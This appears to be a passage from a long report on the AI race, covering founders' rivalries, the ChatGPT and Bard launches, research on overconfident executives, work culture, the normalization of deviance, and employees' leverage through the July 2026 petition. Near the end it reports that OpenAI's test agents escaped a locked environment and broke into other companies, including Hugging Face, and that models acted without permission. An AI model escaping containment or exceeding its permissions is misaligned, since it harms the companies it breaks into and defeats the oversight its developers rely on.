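Many popular accounts explain the race through its leaders. The best known is *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) by the technology journalist Kevin Roose. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, Roose drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of the people racing feared AGI could kill everyone and "decided to build it anyway". The headline of a public radio item, KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), presents the feuds as driving the race. This is an interpretation, and feuds make a more engaging story than economic factors such as the price of chips.

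VandeHei (2026) condensed Roose's portraits of three chief executives for Axios in *How to think about the AI gods*, drawing on the book as well as interviews and podcasts. The summary is therefore one journalist's interpretation of another's account.

Amodei is the "survivalist". He used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. Szilard was the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, pressed America to build the bomb before Nazi Germany did, and then tried to restrain its use. VandeHei concludes that Amodei believes he must reach advanced AI before reckless people do, but can't tell whether he means people in China or at OpenAI. If Amodei mainly fears China, making peace with Altman would do little to slow Anthropic down.

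Altman is the "seller", with a gift for persuasion and an unshakable belief in scale. VandeHei calls his purpose a mystery, and it has puzzled close colleagues too. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. Altman told the court that he was honest. Whoever is right, a reputation for inconsistency gives rivals less reason to trust a promise to slow down.

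Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on proteins, is the "scientist". In this telling, he expected researchers and world leaders to govern the development of AI in a laboratory, and the public to see it only after they had solved the big problems. He also doubted that making language models larger would get so far. He now has to race, though he did not want to. If the portrait is accurate, it counts against the idea that founders set the pace, because he is racing anyway. But he had sold DeepMind to Google, so he may not have been free to choose.

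Musk has spoken most openly about catastrophe, and told the jury that AI could kill everyone. Other founders thought he also wanted control. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman recalled the co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk replying that perhaps it should pass to his children. OpenAI's lawyers attributed his lawsuit to "sour grapes". Fear of catastrophe and a desire for control are compatible, because a person who sincerely fears that the wrong people will control AGI may conclude that he should control it himself.

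Founders can compete in AI without fearing it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Musk's warnings "hysterical" and told developers to "choose hope over fear". His views may have changed since, but an executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to pay for precautions.

These five men disagree about how dangerous AI is and who should control it, but all of them ended up building it. Their beliefs may affect how carefully their companies build it, but showing this would require evidence about particular decisions.

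### The launch of ChatGPT

The best-documented decision of this kind is the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but, by its own later account, kept it from the public to do safety research. Meanwhile, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. At one point, OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with the company's next large model, GPT-4.

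In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project. According to Reuters, he told staff to develop a chatbot as quickly as possible. One person remembered the sudden message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on November 30 and soon had millions of users.

If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March, the rumour brought the launch forward by three to four months. That is an estimate, because OpenAI had only considered the March date, and software often comes out late. The sources are also anonymous and were describing events more than three years old. Still, several people gave matching details, and the account includes a specific trigger, an order and a change of plan, none of which release dates alone could show.

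It is less clear how much caution OpenAI gave up. Reuters describes a faster schedule but doesn't mention any cancelled safety tests. OpenAI already had capable models and a chat project, so its staff did not have to build everything in two weeks. The story is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI hurried, but weaker evidence of how intense the race was. Still, two weeks would have left little time to find problems that appear only when people use a chatbot for real tasks.

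Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but had been holding it back for months, so the rumour may have been misleading. Altman seems to have reacted to the chatbot's existence without knowing when, or whether, Anthropic meant to release it. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave the world little extra time. A company that holds back in secret can look to rivals as if it is about to launch, so restraint probably has to be visible to slow them down.

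Reuters suggests that the AI boom might not have spread so quickly without the rivalry. ChatGPT's launch did upset the plans of much larger companies. But if ChatGPT would have been just as popular in March, the rivalry only brought the boom forward by a few months. It is also unclear how much personal dislike mattered, since another chief executive might have hurried to beat any promising start-up. Knowing how Altman responded to a similar rumour about a company whose leader had never worked for him would help to answer that.

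### From products to share sales

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept reacting to each other. Anthropic released Claude a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2024, according to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. After an update to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more people and money into its own tool, Codex. Competitors in any industry do most of this. A company can copy a successful product without hostility, and perhaps without becoming less cautious.

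Altman and Amodei are hostile to each other, and the hostility grew after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023 and approached Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under Amodei's leadership. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) describes a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". The two companies had been in competing talks with the US military. Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest".

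Goldman asks how much cooperation on safety to expect from two leaders who get on so badly. The same article notes that their companies have tested each other's models for safety, so staff can cooperate to some extent even while their chief executives insult each other. An agreement to slow down would be harder, because each company would have to believe the other's promises when breaking them could be very profitable.

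In 2026 the companies also raced to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had told some investors that it might list as early as September. Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reports that Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet a listed company's obligations that soon. He reportedly told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on timing, and Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush.

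This race also had commercial reasons. The first company to list could influence how investors value the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to count revenue. But outsiders rarely see a leader press for speed against a colleague's caution, as Altman did in the argument with Friar. Friar's caution was financial, so assuming that Altman treats safety staff the same way would be a guess.

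### Evidence from executives in other industries

There are too few AI founders to study statistically, but management researchers have studied hundreds of other executives. Much of this work builds on upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so they interpret it through their own experience, values and personality, and their companies' choices reflect this. Personality should matter most when a leader has a lot of freedom and the facts are ambiguous. Both conditions seem to hold at a young AI company whose founder has to guess how close a rival is.

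In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) tested part of the theory on 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They could not realistically give personality tests, so they looked for outward signs of narcissism in the executives: how prominent their photographs were in annual reports, how often press releases featured them, how often they said "I" in interviews, and how far their pay exceeded that of the second-best-paid executive at their company.

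In a study of a neighbouring industry, companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, but their average performance was about the same as that of other companies. Shareholders with many investments might accept this, because large gains can offset large losses. This reasoning does not apply to a technology whose worst failures could hurt everyone, since success at one company cannot make up for a catastrophe at another. The similarity between the industries makes the study more relevant to AI, but it measured acquisitions and profits, not safety. Bold companies may also choose flamboyant leaders, so the leaders may not be the cause of the boldness.

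Overconfidence is closer to the calculation founders make. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, followed 290 large American companies and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994. They classed executives as overconfident if they kept valuable stock options they could have cashed in, betting their own money on the company's future. The arrival of such an executive was associated with a 25 to 35% rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Companies with overconfident leaders also spent about 15% more on research and development, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*.

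The same study bears on the claim that competition makes leaders' beliefs irrelevant. In its model, executives innovate to prove their talent, and competition makes talent count for more. Suppose that an innovation succeeds 50% of the time under a talented leader. Under an untalented one, it succeeds 40% of the time when competition is weak, but only 10% when it is strong. One executive thinks the odds of being talented are even, and another puts them at 70%:

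| | Expected success, weak competition | Expected success, strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who sees even odds | 45% | 30% |
| Overconfident executive | 47% | 38% |
| Difference | 2 points | 8 points |

Strong competition discourages both overconfident and other chief executives from innovating, but it widens the gap between them. Success also brings a larger reward in a competitive industry because it is better proof of talent. As predicted, overconfidence was more strongly linked to innovation where competition was more intense. The link was also stronger where the chief executive was chairman and president too, or where the company had more cash. If AI companies are similar, competitive pressure could make a founder's personality matter more.

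Executives may hold their options because they know of promising inventions that outsiders have not heard about, rather than because they are overconfident. Galasso and Simcoe found no unusual trend in innovation before an overconfident executive took over, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, a later study with data from 1993 to 2003, also linked overconfidence to more patents, but found greater innovation only in industries that were already innovative, as AI is. More importantly, patents measure invention, and a company can invent a great deal without neglecting safety.

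A board can also change the effect. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) found that overconfident CEOs produced the most breakthrough inventions when their boards had both expertise and power. They produced fewer when the board had power but lacked expertise than when it had little of either. So a powerful board does not necessarily slow an ambitious founder down, and may help the founder go faster if it also has expertise.

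Research on rivalry is the most relevant to the feud between Altman and Amodei. In their NYU Stern summary of *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and Gallo define rivalry as a relationship that grows out of repeated, evenly matched competition. By this definition, two opponents who want the same prize are not necessarily rivals. Altman and Amodei, former colleagues whose companies have been taking the lead from each other, fit the definition well.

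Rivals seem to try harder. A blog post, *Does facing off against rivals increase your performance?*, quotes press coverage of research in which basketball teams blocked more shots and defended more efficiently against rivals. Defending is thought to depend more on effort than shooting does. Rivals also behave worse. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) combined sports records with experiments and found that rivalry was associated with more unsporting conduct, deception and willingness to use unethical negotiating tactics. The records came from Italy's top football league, where players were more likely to commit serious fouls in matches between arch-rivals, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Gavin Kilduff's research on rivalry and unethical behavior was highlighted* (2013).

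Rivalry also seems to increase risk-taking. An archival study and a laboratory experiment in *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) both pointed to this effect. The paper also considered whether a threatening rival might instead make people retreat to safe, familiar strategies. It attributed the greater risk-taking partly to people concentrating on what they could gain and partly to physical arousal.

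Kilduff and his co-authors suggest that reading a news article about a rival company could trigger a "win at all costs" mindset, even without a direct contest. This would fit the rumour of November 2022 very well, but one story is weak support.

Sport and laboratory games differ from AI companies in that a player can commit a foul alone in a second, and a referee can punish it at once. A company takes weeks to prepare a release, so engineers, lawyers and directors all have time to object. They may calm an angry leader, or they may be angry too. Reuters found, for example, that news of the 2023 merger idea infuriated many OpenAI employees. The effect could also spread between companies through imitation. Gupta et al. (2018) found that companies copied a competitor more if its chief executive was charismatic and less if the chief executive was narcissistic.

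The effect of personal rivalry is also hard to separate from that of close competition. Rivals are by definition evenly matched, and a close contest gives companies a reason to hurry even if their leaders like each other. In 2025 OpenAI had roughly three times Anthropic's revenue. Goldman reports that by March 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was about $19 billion. The insults became more public as the gap narrowed, so either could explain why the two companies were in such a hurry.

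## Does a company's internal culture change how fast it moves?

A chief executive can order a launch, but other people have to build the product, test it and decide whether to object. Culture might change their pace in four ways. They may expect to ship quickly, believe that their mission requires them to lead, need many people's approval before acting, or hesitate to pass on bad news. Moving faster is racing in the strict sense only when a company gives up caution to do it. A company gives up a great deal of caution if it moves faster because nobody wants to hear about failed tests, but none if it just holds fewer meetings.

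### Shipping without permission

calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post by an engineer who had just left the company in 2025, describes a place with a strong "bias to action". When the engineer arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues replied that there wasn't one. Researchers started projects without asking anyone, and teams formed around the promising ones. Three or four prototypes of the coding tool Codex were circulating before OpenAI decided to launch it. About 17 people then built the product in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight on most nights and through most weekends. When they asked for more engineers, two joined them from the ChatGPT team the next day.

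The number of people who must agree to a launch can matter as much as how cautious each of them is. Suppose five people assess a risky product, and each has a 20% chance of favouring a launch. If any one of them can go ahead, the product comes out 67% of the time. If all five must agree, it almost never does (0.03%). But requiring all five to agree would also block two-thirds of the products that each person had an 80% chance of favouring. Colleagues influence one another, so the real difference between the two rules would be smaller. OpenAI's leaders still approve launches, so the rule that any one person can go ahead fits its prototypes better than its releases.

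The post is good evidence of speed but gives little evidence of race intensity, because the engineer doesn't mention any test that the Codex team shortened or dropped. The engineer thought safety work at OpenAI was more common than outsiders believed, though it focused more on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons than on AI that seeks power. The engineer was proud of the launch and wrote that other teams worked at a steadier pace.

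OpenAI may have acquired some of these habits from Meta, where many of its engineers used to work. The engineer compared OpenAI to early Meta, which also had a hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", made sense when engineers could repair a broken web page in minutes. Following it is riskier with a model like Llama, because Meta cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

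Musk's style is harsher. In 2022 he told the staff of Twitter, which later became part of xAI's group, that they would need to be "extremely hardcore". xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which would fit a habit of launching first and documenting later, but could also reflect indifference or a staff shortage.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and the company announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But it did not release LaMDA or anything like it for unrestricted public use. Four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained why the company would not let people mass-produce text without controls, saying that it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble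 to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google was losing its advantage. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, a risk that was much smaller for a start-up.

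Bureaucracy also slowed Google down. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. One former employee said that engineers had struggled to get access to Google's best models, and often explored ideas on other companies' models before working out how to get the project through the bureaucracy. Yet two employees said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. The many obstacles to a launch at Google were therefore not necessarily safety checks.

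In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Quartz reports that they gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. According to the Bloomberg investigation, they also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch instead of 99%.

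Employees who tested the chatbot, Bard, found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. In March 2023, members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled the team. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Bard opened to the public soon afterwards.

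This is better evidence of racing than the story of ChatGPT's launch, because it includes a specific standard, a proposal to lower it and a rival's product as the reason. But most of the witnesses were anonymous, some had quarrelled with the company, and others believed that Google had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bias is also only one of the harms a safety test might look for.

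Google then combined its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, presented the merger as a way to make faster progress more safely. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, saw it as an attempt to avoid falling behind. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building models would move into Google DeepMind to simplify decisions. He moved the responsible-AI researchers there too, and said that Google was standardising its launch requirements and testing more for vulnerabilities. If the new requirements were strict, Google may have become faster and more careful than it was in the rush to launch Bard. By May 2026, 900 million people regularly used its chatbot, by then called Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting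 to win the AI race* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this was culture. Releasing a chatbot put Google's search business at risk, but after ChatGPT came out, so did failing to release one. A company that cared only about profit might also have held back and then changed course. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had been "too scared" to show people chatbots because they say dumb things, but also that it had not taken the transformer seriously enough or invested enough in computing power. Timidity, self-interest and underinvestment would all have delayed a launch, so we can't tell from the delay alone which mattered most.

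### Working hours and the 996 week

Working hours are the most visible sign of an intense culture. In China, "996" means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reports that the schedule was spreading in American technology companies as they competed over AI. A weaker job market also let employers demand more. Fortune (2025) notes that Bay Area start-ups were adopting the schedule, which China had outlawed.

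The payments company Ramp looked for signs of weekend work in its customers' card transactions. *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) reports that the share of restaurant, delivery and takeout purchases made between Saturday noon and midnight was clearly higher in January to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The data covered all kinds of San Francisco businesses, not just AI companies, and a meal on a company card is only indirect evidence of work. But employers have become open about their demands, as Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* (2026) describes.

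Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic reported even longer hours, working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former OpenAI worker told the BBC they worked at least 70 hours a week, with crisis meetings, weekend shifts and harsh performance reviews. 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC report, says technology companies have long used short "sprints" before launches, but at AI companies these can turn into permanent overload. At Google, Brin told the Gemini team in February 2025 that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and warned against working more, according to Fortune (2025).

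People who cannot sustain such hours may leave, which makes the hours seem normal to those who stay. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had also worked at OpenAI, stepped down in 2026 after months of illness. Weng wrote to colleagues about no longer being able to keep up the pace a start-up required, according to 凤凰网's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026).

DeepSeek does not fit the idea that Chinese companies work 996 schedules. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, reports Liang's claim that the company has no overtime and no performance targets. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* (2026) adds that managers direct only half the working day, because Liang believes people cannot do research under too much pressure. Liang has a reason to describe his own company favorably,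 but he was speaking to his staff, who would have known if his description was false.

Long hours do not show that a company is careless. DeepSeek has a more relaxed workplace than Anthropic but scored far below it on the AI Safety Index. Extra hours, like extra chips, are a resource that staff could use for testing.

But long hours also use up a team's slack. Suppose a team loses a week's work to a fault six weeks before a launch. A team on 40-hour weeks can catch up by working 48 hours a week for the remaining five. A team already on 90-hour weeks would have to work 108, so in practice it must postpone the launch or leave something out.

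In many past disasters, people skipped safety work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from disasters for AI, describes "permanent rush cultures" in which people recover lost time by cutting safety margins. One of its examples is the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Investigators never agreed on why it sank. At Chernobyl, managers postponed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The delay created a hazard that the late shift did not recognise.

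### When safety becomes a reason to lead

A strong concern for safety should slow a company down, unless staff come to believe that safety depends on their company being ahead, in which case it can speed the company up.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company competes. It also argues that its researchers need the most capable models because some dangers, such as a model deceiving its developers, may not appear in weaker ones. A successful company can also set standards that others copy, and there is some evidence that Anthropic has done so. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its precautions to its models' capabilities, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of their own. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason.

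Critics reply that, by this reasoning, a company should move fast whether it is behind or ahead. A company that is behind has to catch up before it can influence anyone, and one that is ahead cannot pause without handing the lead to someone less careful. The same reasoning also gives the staff most likely to object to a hasty launch the strongest moral reason to accept it.

Anthropic could answer its critics by saying in advance when it would stop. It did promise to pause, but the Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that have weakened or voided such promises. Anthropic could argue that if it paused alone, it would only help less careful rivals, but then its mission places no firm limit on its speed.

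In the race model, fear of what AGI could do can either ease the race or intensify it. Suppose a company values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 6 and a disaster at −10. Its enmity is only 0.2, because it considers losing much better than a disaster. If its staff become convinced that the rival would misuse AGI, and the value they put on the rival's victory falls to −4, enmity rises to 0.7, even though they fear a disaster as much as before. If this company is 0.2 behind the leader, the highest safety level at which the leader can still win then drops from 1 to about 0.29. A safety-minded company in second place could therefore make the leader less careful by being unwilling to lose.

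Anthropic has shown both restraint and haste under the same mission. It held Claude back in 2022, then released it after ChatGPT, when a delay would no longer have kept the public from using chatbots. Belief in safety may slow a company only while its staff think their restraint affects what others do.

It is also unclear whether belief in the mission drives the 90-hour weeks. Many of Anthropic's staff own shares that have risen enormously in value, and some may simply enjoy the work. OpenAI's staff also believe that a great deal is at stake. The former engineer attributed the seriousness there to the goal of building AGI, the hundreds of millions of people who rely on ChatGPT, and the competition.

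Every company in this comparison has at least one other plausible reason for its pace:

| Company | Reported culture | Another possible reason for its pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Small teams start projects without permission | It had no older business to protect |
| Google | Cautious with chatbots until late 2022, then hurried | ChatGPT threatened its search business |
| Anthropic | Staff believe that safety requires being at the frontier | It needs sales to pay for computing power |
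| Meta | Engineers value moving fast | Its advertising income can pay for mistakes |
| xAI | Musk demands extreme commitment | It entered the field late, in 2023 |

There are five companies and at least five other explanations for how fast they move, so more detail about office life cannot show how much culture matters. The accounts also come from different years and from people who chose to speak, and most describe hard work rather than cancelled tests. Staff who move between companies take their habits with them, which makes the cultures harder to tell apart.

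### How warnings come to seem normal

Schedule pressure can make people less cautious without anyone deciding to be reckless. The best-known account of this is sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On early flights, hot gas damaged some of the rings, which the design was not supposed to allow. Because the shuttles had come back safely, engineers and managers analysed the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

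NASA had promised frequent shuttle flights, which made every delay damaging and raised the amount of evidence needed to justify one. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the warning, and the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. Their own managers then withdrew the objection. NASA should have required proof that the launch was safe, but the engineers were expected to prove that it was dangerous.

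Past success had also made the shuttle look safer than it was. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle program. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded. An AI company that cuts testing from six weeks to four and sees no harm after a single release has even less evidence that the shorter testing is safe. But four weeks may now seem normal, and the company will start from there when it next cuts testing.

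Bad news can also fail to reach the people who decide. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk, and collapsed about two and a half years later. They also mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, but Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls. Meta disputed her account.

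In February 2023, a Google employee posted an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, but as with Challenger, the widely shared warning did not stop the launch. Several employees told Bloomberg that Google had since restricted internal discussion with rules against toxicity, which they saw as a way to police speech. In his 2024 note, Pichai praised open discussion but told staff not to "fight over disruptive issues". He may have been thinking mainly of political protests, but an employee with doubts about a product could easily take it as a reason to keep quiet.

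### Can a company install a safety culture?

Between July and September 2023, Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people who work on responsible AI at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024). Many felt that their company's culture was ingrained, and four independently called it "DNA". One, who worked in finance, said the company was not always trying to be at the cutting edge, and that moving slowly left room to do responsible AI properly. Another, at a company based outside the United States, said that people there rarely changed jobs and came to identify with their employer, so their own sense of right and wrong influenced what the company did.

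These are the individual opinions of just 16 people, recruited partly through the researchers' personal contacts. The interviews were mainly about fairness and bias, not catastrophic risks. All 16 named fear of bad publicity as a major reason for companies to act, which suggests that outside pressure matters even where culture seems fixed.

Google became more willing to take risks within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of company DNA. Its earlier caution may have been mostly commercial calculation, or the culture may have been real but its leaders could override it once they felt threatened. Either way, employees' belief that a culture is permanent is not good evidence that it will survive a serious competitor.

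Kroll and colleagues warn executives who want more caution against trying to create the right culture with training, slogans and a new committee. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as legitimate. A good safety culture lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one in an emergency, but the pilot still has to act, and the airline has to accept the consequences.

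Some practices seem to help. Research on "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, finds that they treat small irregularities as warnings, investigate failures without looking for someone to blame, and have people check one another's work. Kroll and colleagues also recommend giving critics a formal role, but they caution that in experiments an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the group saw it as a formality.

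AI companies may find these habits harder to learn than airlines did. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and airlines can build checklists from a long record of crashes. But the worst harms from AI may be rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about such catastrophes and focus on systems already in use, so their lessons apply most directly to the ordinary failures of products like Bard.

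They argue that a company has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, because letting people raise them is not enough. The staff who reviewed Bard had a formal role and recorded their judgement in a risk evaluation. But by Gennai's account, senior leaders in product, research and business were responsible for the decision and could weigh the warning against the drawbacks of waiting.

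## Can employees slow a company down?

When managers overrule a warning, as Google's did over Bard, the staff who gave it can still refuse the work, go public or quit. Most companies could replace such staff, but frontier AI companies depend on people who are much harder to find.

### Why researchers have leverage

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's guess that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. More people now know how, but they have also become more expensive to hire. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that bidding in 2025 pushed some researchers' pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep their best people.

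An employee's leverage depends on how hard they are to replace. Suppose a researcher threatens to leave unless the company spends two more weeks on testing. The company would save time by agreeing if losing her would set the project back six months, but it can ignore the threat if it could replace her in a few days. A specialist in training large models therefore has more power over a launch than someone who writes safety reports, even if the report writer knows more about the dangers.

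Brookings expects employees' power to grow as the technology becomes more important. It could also shrink, because the companies are trying to automate their own research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. If AI systems take over more of the research too, losing a researcher will hurt a company less, and staff could lose their leverage just as progress speeds up.

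Staff don't always use their leverage for caution, either. In 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman.

### Shares, secrecy and selection

Many employees are granted shares that vest, or become theirs, only if they stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Few people give up that much money, and those who stay have a stake in the company's growth. In 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could let more employees afford to quit by selling their own.

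Confidentiality terms limit what employees can reveal. A former employee can say that a company is reckless but usually can't publish the test results that would prove it. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements went further and barred departing staff from criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry.

Departures can also change the views of a workforce without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees worry about its pace. Each year, 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave, and 20% of their replacements are worried. After three years, about 21 of the 100 employees are worried. If 40% of the replacements are worried, as in the original staff, the number falls only to about 29.

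Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), former employee Daniel Kokotajlo believed that resignations had greatly reduced the number of researchers working on AGI safety there. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, was among those who left, and he complained that safety had "taken a backseat". Some of them had joined rivals by 2026, when Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* as employees of Anthropic, and John Schulman signed it as chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab. The departures may therefore have made OpenAI less cautious while making a rival more cautious.

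### The July petition

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy made on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, and by September there were more than 1,300.

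They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of how many employees had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
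|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, because some of the signatories counted there worked in other parts of Google. They are also a poor measure of support among researchers, since recruiters and salespeople could sign too. But the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large, which is consistent with worried people having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. It may also be easier for employees to sign when their chief executive has signed, as Amodei did.

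OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so signing it was hardly an act of defiance. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The petition asked the government to prepare tools, which required very little of the companies. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may dislike publicity, but others may have feared for their careers.

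Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement. Both could be right, since a statement with modest demands can attract many supporters without putting much pressure on anyone.

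The petition caused no obvious delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pauses as partly a response to employees' concerns. But by the day the petition came out, Altman had already said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

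The petition had a clearer effect on politics. It gave outsiders evidence that people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development.

### Coxon's resignation

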